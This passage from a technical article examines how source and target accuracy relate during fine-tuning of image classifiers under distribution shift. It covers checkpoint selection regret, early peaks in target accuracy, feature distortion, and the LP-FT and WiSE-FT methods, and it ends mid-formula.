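The shift changes the centre from μ to aμ + bΔ and the standard deviation from σ to cσ, where a, b and c are fixed positive numbers and Δ is a random vector of length 1. The classes may therefore move closer together or farther apart, shift in a direction unrelated to the original problem, and become more or less spread out.

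A linear classifier has a list of weights θ, which we can scale to length 1. It answers +1 if the inner product θ·x is positive and −1 otherwise. Its source and target accuracies are related as follows:

1. For source images of class +1, θ·x has a mean of θ·μ and a standard deviation of σ. The probability that it is positive is Φ(θ·μ / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By symmetry, the accuracy on class −1 is the same, so probit(source) = θ·μ / σ.
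2. For target images of class +1, the mean is a(θ·μ) + b(θ·Δ) and the standard deviation is cσ. Dividing one by the other gives probit(target) = (a/c) × probit(source) + (b/(cσ)) × θ·Δ.
3. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it. The product θ·Δ is then typically about 1/√d, which is close to zero.
4. The last term therefore nearly vanishes, and all such classifiers lie close to a line with slope a/c on the probit scale.

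With a = 0.7 and c = 1, a classifier with 90% source accuracy should have about 81.5% target accuracy, and one with 76% should have about 69%. Miller and colleagues simulated this case in 100,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched the predictions. Nearest neighbours and another nonlinear method followed the same line, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

The theory also predicts that the trend will weaken if the scatter changes shape instead of growing or shrinking by the same factor in every direction. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding equally strong noise in all directions changes the shape. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 images, the R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, which preserves the shape.

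This is good evidence that the shape of the data matters, but the model omits other features of real shifts. For example, its line always passes through 50% on both tests, while the fitted line for ImageNetV2 gives a target accuracy of 38% at a source accuracy of 50%.

The last term in step 2 explains why pretraining can help. Extra training data may contain information about Δ, so θ·Δ no longer has to be close to zero. If θ·Δ is positive, the classifier lies above the line. A model trained only on source images has no such information, so its checkpoints should stay near the line throughout the run. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on source images could gradually reduce θ·Δ, which would lower the model's effective robustness.

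### When source and target accuracy peak at the same time

Miller and colleagues point out that if a shift follows the trend, choosing the best model for the target reduces to choosing the best one on the source. For checkpoints, let source(t) and target(t) be the two accuracies at time t, and suppose that

target(t) = β(source(t)),

where β, the baseline, always increases with source accuracy. The checkpoint with the highest source accuracy then also has the highest target accuracy. The two peak times are equal and selection regret is zero, however large the gap is. A model could lose 56 points on ImageNet-R and source validation could still find its best checkpoint.

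Real checkpoints won't lie exactly on the baseline. If each is within e points of it, selection regret can't exceed 2e, because at worst the selected checkpoint is e points below the baseline and the best one is e points above. Miller and colleagues conjecture that models trained only on source data stay within one point of the baseline for shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2. If every checkpoint does too, regret on ImageNetV2 is at most two points.

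### When the peaks separate

If ρ(t) is the effective robustness at time t, then

target(t) = β(source(t)) + ρ(t).

A constant ρ raises or lowers the whole target curve and leaves its peak where it was. Only changes in ρ during the run can separate the peaks. Writing ′ for a rate of change, the rate of change of target accuracy is

target′ = β′ × source′ + ρ′.

Here β′ is the slope of the baseline at the current source accuracy, the number of target points that one more source point is worth. On a smooth curve, target accuracy peaks where this sum is zero, which means that

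β′ × source′ = −ρ′.

At the moment when source accuracy peaks, source′ is zero, so target accuracy is changing at exactly the rate ρ′. If each curve has a single peak, there are three cases:

- If effective robustness is falling at that moment, target accuracy is already falling too, so it peaked earlier. Source accuracy was still creeping up, but too slowly to make up for the loss of effective robustness.
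- If effective robustness is still rising, target accuracy is rising as well and will peak later.
- If effective robustness is not changing, both accuracies peak together.

The following invented numbers illustrate the first case. The baseline is β(x) = x − 20, so an ordinary model's accuracy would be 20 points lower on the target than on the source.

| Epoch | Source accuracy | Baseline | Effective robustness | Target accuracy |
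|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | **6.0 points** | 66.0% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 62.0% | 5.5 points | 67.5% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 63.0% | 4.8 points | **67.8%** |
| 4 | 83.5% | 63.5% | 3.9 points | 67.4% |
| 5 | **83.6%** | 63.6% | 3.0 points | 66.6% |

Source accuracy peaks at epoch 5, effective robustness at epoch 1 and target accuracy at epoch 3. From epoch 2 to epoch 3, source accuracy rises by 1.0 point and effective robustness falls by 0.7 points, so target accuracy rises by 0.3 points. From epoch 3 to epoch 4, source accuracy rises by only 0.5 points and effective robustness falls by 0.9, so target accuracy falls by 0.4.

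Source validation picks epoch 5, where target accuracy is 66.6%. Oracle selection picks epoch 3, where it is 67.8%, so selection regret is 1.2 points. From epoch 3 to epoch 5, the model loses 1.8 points of effective robustness, but higher source accuracy offsets 0.6 points of that loss. Picking the checkpoint with the highest effective robustness would be worse than source validation, because it would select epoch 1, which has the lowest target accuracy.

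In the second case, target accuracy keeps rising after source accuracy peaks. If source accuracy falls by 0.1 points in the epoch after its peak while effective robustness rises by 0.4, target accuracy rises by 0.3 points under the same baseline, and a team that stops at the source peak misses that gain.

### How far apart the peaks can be

The distance between the peaks depends on how flat the source curve is near its top. Suppose source accuracy is k × u² points below its maximum at u epochs from its peak, effective robustness falls steadily by r points per epoch, and the baseline has slope m. Setting the rate of change of target accuracy to zero then gives two results:

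- Target accuracy peaks r / (2mk) epochs before source accuracy.
- Selection regret is r² / (4mk) points.

With m = 1, r = 0.2 and k = 0.05, target accuracy peaks two epochs before source accuracy, and the regret is 0.2 points. With a flatter source curve (k = 0.01), target accuracy peaks ten epochs before source accuracy, and the regret is 1 point. A slow loss of effective robustness therefore causes the most regret in long runs where source accuracy has almost stopped improving. Doubling the rate of loss, r, doubles the distance between the peaks and quadruples the regret.

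A steeper baseline keeps the peaks closer together because each point of source accuracy brings a larger gain in target accuracy. On the fitted line for ImageNetV2, one more source point corresponds to about 1.2 more target points at a source accuracy of 76%. Below the knee on ImageNet-A, it corresponds to almost no gain, so where target accuracy peaks would depend almost entirely on changes in effective robustness and on noise.

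The equation for target accuracy holds for any run because ρ is the remainder after the baseline. It predicts the order of the peaks only if effective robustness changes in a regular way, and a team can't measure ρ to check this without target labels. When training starts from random weights, the results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNetV2 suggest that ρ stays near zero, so the peaks should be close together apart from noise. However, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the trend between source and target accuracy can turn negative when models train until they fit wrong labels, but stays positive if training stops earlier. When fine-tuning starts from a model pretrained on larger and more varied data, Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness rises, peaks and then falls while source accuracy is still improving, which is the condition for target accuracy to peak first.

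## How target accuracy changes during fine-tuning

A fall in effective robustness during fine-tuning lowers target accuracy only if it outweighs the gain from rising source accuracy. Studies that tested many checkpoints found that this sometimes happens. The clearest early peaks in target accuracy come from models fine-tuned for many epochs on only 16 images per class. Results from fine-tuning on all of ImageNet are mixed. Some widely cited "robustness peaks" aren't peaks in target accuracy.

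### Effective robustness can peak while target accuracy rises

Andreassen and colleagues tested their models after every epoch. For ImageNet, they used Big Transfer (BiT) networks, a family of large ResNets, pretrained on JFT. The target sets were ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. They also took networks pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21K or JFT and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10.1 as the target.

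The pretrained models' effective robustness started near zero. On ImageNetV2, it rose to about the level of zero-shot CLIP, then fell to about one percentage point or less by the end of fine-tuning. One of these models kept some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, where its accuracy levelled off at about 60%. Andreassen and colleagues don't know why these two sets differ from ImageNetV2. Networks trained from random weights never showed significant effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or CIFAR-10.1.

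Source and target accuracy both kept rising while effective robustness shrank, so the epoch with the highest effective robustness was not the best one to deploy. On the ImageNetV2 baseline, for example, a model whose source accuracy rises from 70% to 80% still gains 6.6 points of target accuracy even if it loses five points of effective robustness.

Part of the peak also comes from how effective robustness is measured. A perfectly robust model, with the same accuracy on both tests, would have an effective robustness equal to the baseline's gap between source and target accuracy. This is the highest score a model can get without doing better on the target than on the source. It is only 2.5 points at a source accuracy of 10%, and it grows to about 13 points before shrinking again as source accuracy improves. When Andreassen and colleagues divided effective robustness by this maximum, the result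 mostly declined throughout fine-tuning, so robustness seems to start falling much earlier than the peak.

The pretrained BiT networks were linear probes. Only their last layer was trained and their features stayed fixed, so damage to the features can't explain their loss of effective robustness. The new last layer started from random weights, so early accuracy was low on every test. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Andreassen and colleagues compared last-layer training with training all the weights in six other networks. Effective robustness was about the same either way, although full training reached higher final accuracy.

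### Model size, pretraining data and the replay buffer

Larger BiT networks had higher peaks in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and the same was mostly true on CIFAR-10.1. More varied pretraining data also raised the peaks on CIFAR-10.1, where networks pretrained on JFT generally had the highest peaks and those pretrained on ImageNet-1k the lowest. The smallest network was an exception to both patterns. Its peak was highest after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, and Andreassen and colleagues could not explain why.

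To separate the amount of data from its variety, they compared networks pretrained on random fractions of JFT. Peak effective robustness rose with the number of images up to 32 million and then levelled off. They suspect it levelled off because every network got the same number of pretraining steps, which would leave the networks with more data undertrained. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K lost about one point of peak effective robustness if they also trained on ImageNet-1k before moving to CIFAR-10, which suggests that narrowing the data does lasting harm.

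A network fine-tuned on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images had higher effective robustness but lower source accuracy than one fine-tuned on 5,000 random images. Andreassen and colleagues tried to get both high effective robustness and high source accuracy by starting with all the images and gradually removing the easy ones, but this did not change the final effective robustness.

They also tested whether the model loses robustness because it forgets its pretraining data. A common remedy for forgetting is a replay buffer, which keeps showing the model some of its old training images while it learns the new task. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 1, 10 or 100 batches of ImageNet images for every CIFAR-10 batch. Without replay, the network's ImageNet accuracy dropped from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With replay, ImageNet accuracy was still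 63% at the end, but the network retained no more effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 than it did without replay.

Keeping the pretrained classifier by matching CIFAR-10's classes to ImageNet's also failed to preserve effective robustness, as did penalizing changes to its pretrained weights. These results are good evidence that a model can retain its ability to do its old task and still lose effective robustness. They are weaker evidence about CLIP and ImageNet-R, because the replay test used a small network and a mild shift.

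### Early peaks with 16 images per class

Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, found a true early peak in target accuracy. They fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16 on 16 ImageNet photographs per class, or 16,000 in total. They initialized the classifier with CLIP's text encoder, so training began with a working zero-shot model. Training lasted 50 epochs of 250 steps each.

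The best checkpoints came at epochs 3 to 7. After that, accuracy fell a little on the source and more on the targets. The table shows three early checkpoints and the last one. The paper's own selection rule gave the first two, and Wang, Liu and Kong got the third by tuning on the ImageNet validation images.

| Checkpoint | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Target mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
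| Epoch 3 | 72.58% | 65.54% | 49.39% | 50.72% | 78.12% | 60.94% |
| Epoch 4 | 72.75% | 65.54% | 49.02% | 51.04% | 77.69% | 60.82% |
| Chosen by source accuracy | 72.82% | 65.45% | 48.76% | 51.05% | 77.39% | 60.66% |
| Epoch 50 (last) | 72.32% | 64.85% | 48.10% | 49.03% | 75.33% | 59.33% |

From epoch 3 to epoch 50, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on ImageNet-R, 1.7 on ImageNet-A, 1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.7 on ImageNetV2, compared with 0.3 on the source. The drop on ImageNetV2 amounts to 69 images and could be partly chance. The drop on ImageNet-R is much too large to be chance, because the last checkpoint's accuracy on it had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points when the researchers repeated the full run with three different sets of training photographs.

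No checkpoint in the table is best on every dataset, and source accuracy is highest at a slightly later checkpoint than accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Source validation would still have worked fairly well here. It recovers 1.3 of the 1.6 points of mean target accuracy that the last checkpoint loses relative to epoch 3. Its selection regret is at least 0.7 points on ImageNet-R and 0.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, and close to zero on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. However, a team with only 16 labelled images per class doesn't have 50,000 more for validation.

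Longer runs lowered the last checkpoint's accuracy on the targets but not on the source. After 20, 50 and 100 epochs, mean target accuracy was 60.1%, 59.3% and 58.6%, while source accuracy stayed between 72.3% and 72.6%. The last checkpoint of the 100-epoch run had a mean target accuracy 2.3 points lower than epoch 3 of the 50-epoch run, but source validation can't distinguish the two because both had a source accuracy of 72.58%.

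The effect was larger with DINOv2, an image model pretrained without captions or labels. It has no text encoder to supply the initial classifier, so this run started with random classifier weights and lasted 150 epochs.

| Epoch | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Target mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 77.32% | 69.48% | 51.50% | 54.12% | 64.45% | 59.89% |
| 32 | 77.73% | 69.60% | 50.26% | 53.20% | 60.92% | 58.50% |
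| 47 | 77.40% | 69.14% | 49.82% | 52.00% | 60.24% | 57.80% |
| 150 (last) | 77.01% | 68.25% | 47.88% | 48.44% | 57.66% | 55.56% |

Between epochs 11 and 150, accuracy fell by 6.8 points on ImageNet-R, 5.7 on ImageNet-A and 3.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, but by only 0.3 on the source. Selecting among these four checkpoints by source validation gives epoch 32. Compared with epoch 11, its accuracy is 3.5 points lower on ImageNet-R but marginally higher on ImageNetV2, so a robustness check that used only ImageNetV2 would have missed the drop.

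Wang, Liu and Kong also compared early and final checkpoints for four other ways of adapting CLIP, including LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. The early checkpoint had higher mean target accuracy in all four cases, by 1.3 to 4.1 points. In three of them, the final checkpoint had higher source accuracy, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, so selecting by source validation would have picked the final checkpoint.

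### The gF1 rule

The early checkpoints in these comparisons came from a rule that Wang, Liu and Kong call gF1. It uses about 50 images per class from LAION-400M, found by searching the captions for the class name, so it needs no labelled target images or held-out source images. The labels are noisy. For example, a search for "lemon" also returned a lemon-yellow umbrella.

These images don't work as an ordinary validation set. During the CLIP run, accuracy on them kept falling, so picking the highest value would select the original model. Accuracy on the 16,000 training photographs kept rising, so picking by that would select the last checkpoint. The gF1 rule looks for a compromise between the two:

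gF1(t) = 2 × G(t) × P(t) / (G(t) + P(t))

G(t) is the training accuracy of checkpoint t minus the lowest training accuracy of any checkpoint in the run. P(t) is the same calculation using accuracy on the retrieved images. G measures how much the model has gained on its task, and P measures how much of its earlier ability it has preserved. The formula is the harmonic mean of G and P, which is low if either is low. The following invented run shows how it works.

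| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Retrieved accuracy | G | P | gF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 43% | 10 | 5 | **6.7** |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | 20 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 95% | 38% | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The rule picks checkpoint 2. A plain average of the two accuracies would pick checkpoint 4, because training accuracy changes much more than retrieved accuracy. Subtracting the minimum also helped in the real CLIP run, where gF1 selected a checkpoint with a mean target accuracy of 60.9%, compared with 60.2% for the harmonic mean of the unadjusted accuracies.

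With gF1, the CLIP run stops at epoch 3. The choice stayed at epoch 3 or 4 when the researchers used 25, 50 or 100 retrieved images per class, and when they used images whose captions matched the class name more or less closely. They also prove that no other checkpoint can beat the chosen one on one of the two accuracies without doing worse on the other. The proof covers only the training and retrieved images, so it doesn't guarantee anything about sketches.

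gF1 is also biased towards the middle of the run. If training accuracy always rises and retrieved accuracy always falls, the first and last checkpoints both score zero, as in the example, so gF1 can't choose either of them, even when one is the best. On two benchmarks where the target contains different subtypes of the training classes, such as other breeds of dog, the last checkpoint was better than gF1's choice on both source and target, though by less than 0.2 points.

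With DINOv2, gF1 selected epoch 32, while picking the epoch with the highest accuracy on the retrieved images gave epoch 11. Epoch 11 had a mean target accuracy 1.4 points higher and a source accuracy 0.4 points lower, so gF1 may stop too late for a team that cares mainly about the target. The simpler method could work here because a randomly initialized classifier starts near chance, so accuracy on the retrieved images has to rise before it can fall.

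### Class names and attributes in runs on all of ImageNet

*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026) tracks six pretrained image-text models during fine-tuning on ImageNet. Two are OpenAI's CLIP models. The other four come from DFN and MetaCLIP, later projects that trained similar models on other web data. The researchers fine-tuned each model with four kinds of text, for 24 runs in total. The simplest kind used only class names, and the others added descriptions of each class's visual attributes in different ways.

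Each run was a single pass through ImageNet, with about 650 updates on batches of 2,000 images. Each run produced 11 checkpoints, saved after the model had seen 0.25%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the training images. In all 24 runs, the last checkpoint had the highest source accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after source accuracy peaks.

Onda and colleagues used two tests. In the class-name test, which measures the usual target accuracy, the model matches an image to captions such as "a photo of a goldfish". In the attribute test, the captions describe the object without naming it, for example by its orange-red body and forked tail. For ImageNet-trained models, the paper's supplementary tables report when attribute-test accuracy peaked, but they give class-name accuracy only before fine-tuning and at the selected checkpoint. The next table shows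 class-name accuracy for the runs that trained on names alone.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN5B ViT-H/14 | 83.9% → 87.8% | 78.0% → 81.4% | 91.5% → 89.7% | 72.5% → 71.7% |
| DFN2B ViT-L/14 | 81.8% → 86.0% | 75.1% → 78.8% | 88.8% → 88.4% | 68.6% → 68.4% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 80.3% → 86.3% | 73.1% → 79.1% | 90.3% → 90.6% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
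| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 79.0% → 85.7% | 72.2% → 78.0% | 88.9% → 89.0% | 67.5% → 67.5% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 73.3% → 85.0% | 67.3% → 77.6% | 83.5% → 86.0% | 57.3% → 61.4% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 63.1% → 75.4% | 54.7% → 64.7% | 65.0% → 64.8% | 41.2% → 42.6% |

Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2 in every run, including those with attribute descriptions. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch it mostly changed little, although source accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points. Repeated tests of the same checkpoint differed by about 0.2 points, and Onda and colleagues advise caution with differences below half a point. Of the 24 runs, 9 ended more than half a point below the pretrained model on ImageNet-R, and 8 did on ImageNet-Sketch. The largest drops were 2.4 and 1.9 points. In these runs, target accuracy must have peaked before the end, possibly before fine-tuning began. DFN5B, which had the highest source accuracy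 before fine-tuning, lost accuracy on both sets with every kind of text.

The other runs may have peaked early too. If a model had gained three points on ImageNet-R by the fifth checkpoint and lost two of them by the eleventh, the table would show only a one-point gain.

These drops are much smaller than the 12.3 points that a CLIP model lost on ImageNet-R in Xiao and colleagues' ten-epoch runs. The OpenAI ViT-B/32 in the table lost only 0.3 points, although its ImageNet accuracy was almost the same as that model's both before and after fine-tuning. Similar gains in source accuracy can therefore come with very different drops in target accuracy. Xiao and colleagues used nearly 40 times as many updates, but they also used a different training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the larger drop came from longer training.

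Attribute retrieval peaked before the selected checkpoint in 40 of 72 cases across the three target sets, often much earlier. The timing depended strongly on the training text. The table shows how much of ImageNet the model had trained on by the peak, for runs using names alone and runs using the name and attributes in one ordinary caption. Each cell lists the values for ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, in that order.

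| Model | Names only | Names and attributes |
|---|---|---|
| DFN5B ViT-H/14 | 100%, 10%, 100% | 1%, 1%, 1% |
| DFN2B ViT-L/14 | 100%, 100%, 0.25% | 1%, 2%, 1% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 100%, 80%, 100% | 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.5% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% |

The 0.25% for DFN2B on ImageNet-Sketch ties with the last checkpoint. In the right-hand column, five of the six models peaked within the first 2% of the data. DFN5B then lost 8.7 points of attribute retrieval on ImageNetV2, 6.2 on ImageNet-R and 9.2 on ImageNet-Sketch.

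These early peaks don't show a conflict between source and target, because attribute retrieval on ordinary ImageNet photographs also peaked early in the same DFN5B run, after 0.5% of the data, and then fell by 10.6 points. Class-name accuracy on ImageNetV2 ended 3.5 points above its starting value. The model probably got better at matching names but worse at matching descriptions because the name in each caption was enough to identify the class. A team that needs to find images by description should validate on that task, since class-name accuracy can rise while retrieval by description gets worse.

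The type of target still affected when attribute retrieval peaked. The peak came before the selected checkpoint in 11 of 24 cases on ImageNet photographs and in 65 of 72 cases on birds and butterflies from other datasets. Each case is a single run, so the exact peak times may not repeat with another seed.

### Adversarial robustness in 231 fine-tuned models

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked robustness by training step because a fine-tuned model can change a great deal within one epoch. They fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K with seven methods, from a linear probe to full fine-tuning, and produced 231 models. They measured adversarial robustness on five datasets as accuracy on adversarial examples, in which an attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range.

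Adversarial robustness usually peaked within three epochs. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for four of the methods, including full fine-tuning. Adversarial robustness rose to about 25% at step 400, then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model gradually learns weak cues that predict the class well but are easy for an attacker to disturb.

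Li and colleagues found that adversarial robustness peaked early in fine-tuning, but they found no such pattern for natural shifts. For natural shifts, they used DomainNet, which depicts the same 345 classes in photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles. They fine-tuned each model on one domain and tested it on the others. Target accuracy closely followed source accuracy throughout training, without a trade-off. The early peak in adversarial robustness is therefore no reason to expect an early peak in accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, which they did not test.

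The difference from the 16-image runs may come from the starting point and the amount of data. A model pretrained on ImageNet-21K needs a new classifier for DomainNet's classes, so source and target accuracy both start low and have room to rise together. DomainNet also has many more training images per class, which makes them harder for the model to memorize. Li and colleagues could also have missed a short peak, because after the first 1,000 steps they tested the shifted domains only at intervals of 2,000 steps or more.

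## Why fine-tuning lowers target accuracy, and two methods that limit the loss

Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet can lower its accuracy on ImageNet-R by more than ten points. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) attributes such losses to feature distortion. A network's features are its internal description of an image, and its last layer, the head, turns them into class scores. Fine-tuning changes the features of images like the training images more than those of other images. The head adapts to the changed features, so it works less well on images whose features changed less.

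### Feature distortion in a two-layer model

Kumar and colleagues study a model simple enough to analyse exactly. It predicts a number f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns the input x into features and the vector v is the head. Training reduces the squared error (f(x) − y)². For one training example, the gradient with respect to B is

2 × (f(x) − y) × v xᵀ.

Every update to B is therefore a multiple of v xᵀ. If an input u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, xᵀu is zero, so the features Bu never change. The head v does change, and it applies to every input.

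A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the correct answer is y = 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the pretrained feature is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which is ideal because multiplying it by 5 gives the correct answer. All the training inputs lie on the first axis, for example (1, 0), whose answer is 3. The target input is (0, 1), whose answer is 4.

1. A linear probe keeps the feature fixed and fits only the head. It needs v × 0.6 = 3, so v = 5. On the target input it predicts 5 × 0.8 = 4, which is correct.
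2. Full fine-tuning, with a head that starts at zero, changes v and the feature's first weight, b₁, together. The second weight stays at 0.8 because x₂ is zero in all the training data. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −0.36. Training stops when v × b₁ = 3, which gives b₁ ≈ 1.78 and v ≈ 1.68.
3. The fine-tuned model is correct on the training input, since 1.68 × 1.78 ≈ 3. On the target input it predicts 1.68 × 0.8 ≈ 1.34 instead of 4.

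The head never reached 5 because the growth of b₁ accounted for part of the fit. Stopping earlier wouldn't help, because the target prediction grows steadily from 0 to 1.34 as the head grows from 0 to 1.68. The last checkpoint therefore has the best target prediction of the run, though it is still poor.

The probe does better here only because the pretrained feature is good. If pretraining had produced 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂ instead, the probe would predict −4 on the target input and the fine-tuned model would predict −1.34. Both would be wrong, but the fine-tuned model's prediction would be closer to the correct value of 4.

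### The conditions of the theorem

For models with many inputs and features, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower limit on the target error L of the fine-tuned model. It holds at every moment of training:

√L ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ² / ‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here k is the number of features and w is the list of weights in the correct rule. The other symbols correspond to the theorem's conditions:

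- ε is the error in the pretrained features. If it is large, the right-hand side is negative and the limit is empty.
- σ measures how much the target inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. It is positive only if they vary in every direction, including those missing from the training data. This is the sense in which the shift must be large.
- θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the missing directions. The cosine must be above zero, so the features must respond to inputs in those directions.
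- φ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one. It is usually large for a head that starts at zero or at random.

The theory predicts that as the pretrained features approach the ideal, the linear probe's target error becomes negligible compared with the fine-tuned model's. When the features are slightly wrong, fine-tuning still has the lower source error because it can correct them for the training data.

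Real networks aren't linear, and a change made for one image affects the features of all the others. Kumar and colleagues measured this on Living-17, a set of 17 animal classes whose source and target images show different subtypes, such as black bears and polar bears. Fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. The source features moved farther, as the theory predicts and as they did in nine of ten such comparisons. But the target features moved nearly as far, whereas in the linear model, features in the missing directions don't move at all.

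### Results on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probes on ten distribution shifts, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. They used source accuracy to choose the learning rate and when to stop training. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% on the source and 59.3% on the target, while linear probes averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. About a third of fine-tuning's target accuracy deficit comes from DomainNet, where fine-tuning on a small set of sketches also gave lower source accuracy than linear probes.

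The linear probe had higher target accuracy than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, all except the mild shifts ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1. The result also depended on the quality of the pretrained features. When the researchers repeated the Living-17 test with a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning reached 71% target accuracy and the probe reached 66%.

For the ImageNet runs, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 with a randomly initialized head. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the same model but started from the zero-shot head, which CLIP's text encoder supplies. The table's zero-shot scores come from Wortsman and colleagues, and its linear-probe scores come from Kumar and colleagues.

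| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 48.2% | 49.8% |
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 46.4% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuned, random head | 81.7% | 71.5% | 52.4% | 40.5% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuned, zero-shot head | 81.3% | 70.9% | 65.6% | 46.3% | 36.7% |

The two fine-tuned models have almost the same source accuracy, but the one that started from the zero-shot head is 13 points better on ImageNet-R. This fits the theory that a poor starting head causes much of the loss in target accuracy, though the two teams also used different learning rates. But even the model that started from the zero-shot head scored 12 points lower on ImageNet-R than zero-shot CLIP, so a good starting head doesn't prevent all of the loss.

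Feature distortion can't be the whole explanation either, because the linear probe lost 7 points on ImageNet-R without changing any features. That loss must come from the new head, which was trained only on ImageNet photographs.

### Early stopping and the best checkpoint of a poor run

Training for too long explains at most part of fine-tuning's lower target accuracy. Kumar and colleagues used target accuracy to choose the stopping point and learning rate for both fine-tuning and the linear probe. Fine-tuning's average target accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3%, still 5.8 points below the linear probe's 67.1%.

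On the four ImageNet sets, the fine-tuning scores did not change. Either source validation had already found the best checkpoint for all four, or the search covered too few checkpoints to find a better one. In the first case, selection regret was zero even though the selected model was 18 points behind the linear probe on ImageNet-R. This is possible because selection regret compares a checkpoint only with others from the same run, which may all be poor.

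Stopping and tuning made a larger difference on satellite images from new continents, where they raised fine-tuning's accuracy from 32.0% to 40.2%, above the linear probe's 37.1%. This result is an exception to Kumar and colleagues' statement that fine-tuning never outperforms linear probing at any point in training. It may not contradict the theorem, since they suspect that the pretrained features for satellite images are not very good.

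### Linear probing, then fine-tuning

If a poor starting head causes the damage, the obvious remedy is to train the head first. Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) first fits a linear probe, then trains all the weights, starting from the probe's head. In the two-dimensional example, the second stage starts at v = 5, where the training error is already zero, so the weights don't change and the target prediction stays at 4. Kumar and colleagues prove the same for any number of dimensions, but only for perfect pretrained features.

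In their experiments, LP-FT averaged 85.7% source accuracy and 68.9% target accuracy, and both averages were higher than those of fine-tuning and linear probing. On ImageNet, its source accuracy matched fine-tuning's 81.7%. The reported averages imply that LP-FT's mean accuracy over the four ImageNet target sets was about 60.6%, compared with 58.1% for linear probing and 48.1% for fine-tuning. LP-FT trained for five epochs in each of its two stages, the same total as the ten epochs used for ordinary fine-tuning.

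The better head may not account for all of this gain. On ImageNet, the second stage of LP-FT used learning rates a tenth of those used for ordinary fine-tuning, and a smaller learning rate can itself protect target accuracy. Kumar and colleagues chose these rates because they gave the best source accuracy in their other experiments, and they report that this choice had little effect on the comparison. As the theory predicts, LP-FT moved the features far less than fine-tuning did, and on Living-17 it moved them less than a tenth as far.

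LP-FT and ordinary fine-tuning can reach the same source accuracy but very different target accuracies. Kumar and colleagues used both methods to fine-tune a network on CIFAR-10, then tested it on STL, another set of small photographs with nearly the same classes. They picked a checkpoint from each method with a source accuracy of 97.2%. The LP-FT checkpoint scored 90.2% on STL, and the ordinary fine-tuning checkpoint scored 81.8%.

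LP-FT doesn't always beat the plain linear probe. With CLIP ViT-B/16 on Living-17, the probe reached 87.6% on the target, LP-FT 86.1% and fine-tuning 81.5%.

### Averaging weights with WiSE-FT

WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning, repairs the model after training. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tune a zero-shot model in the usual way and then average its weights before and after:

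θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

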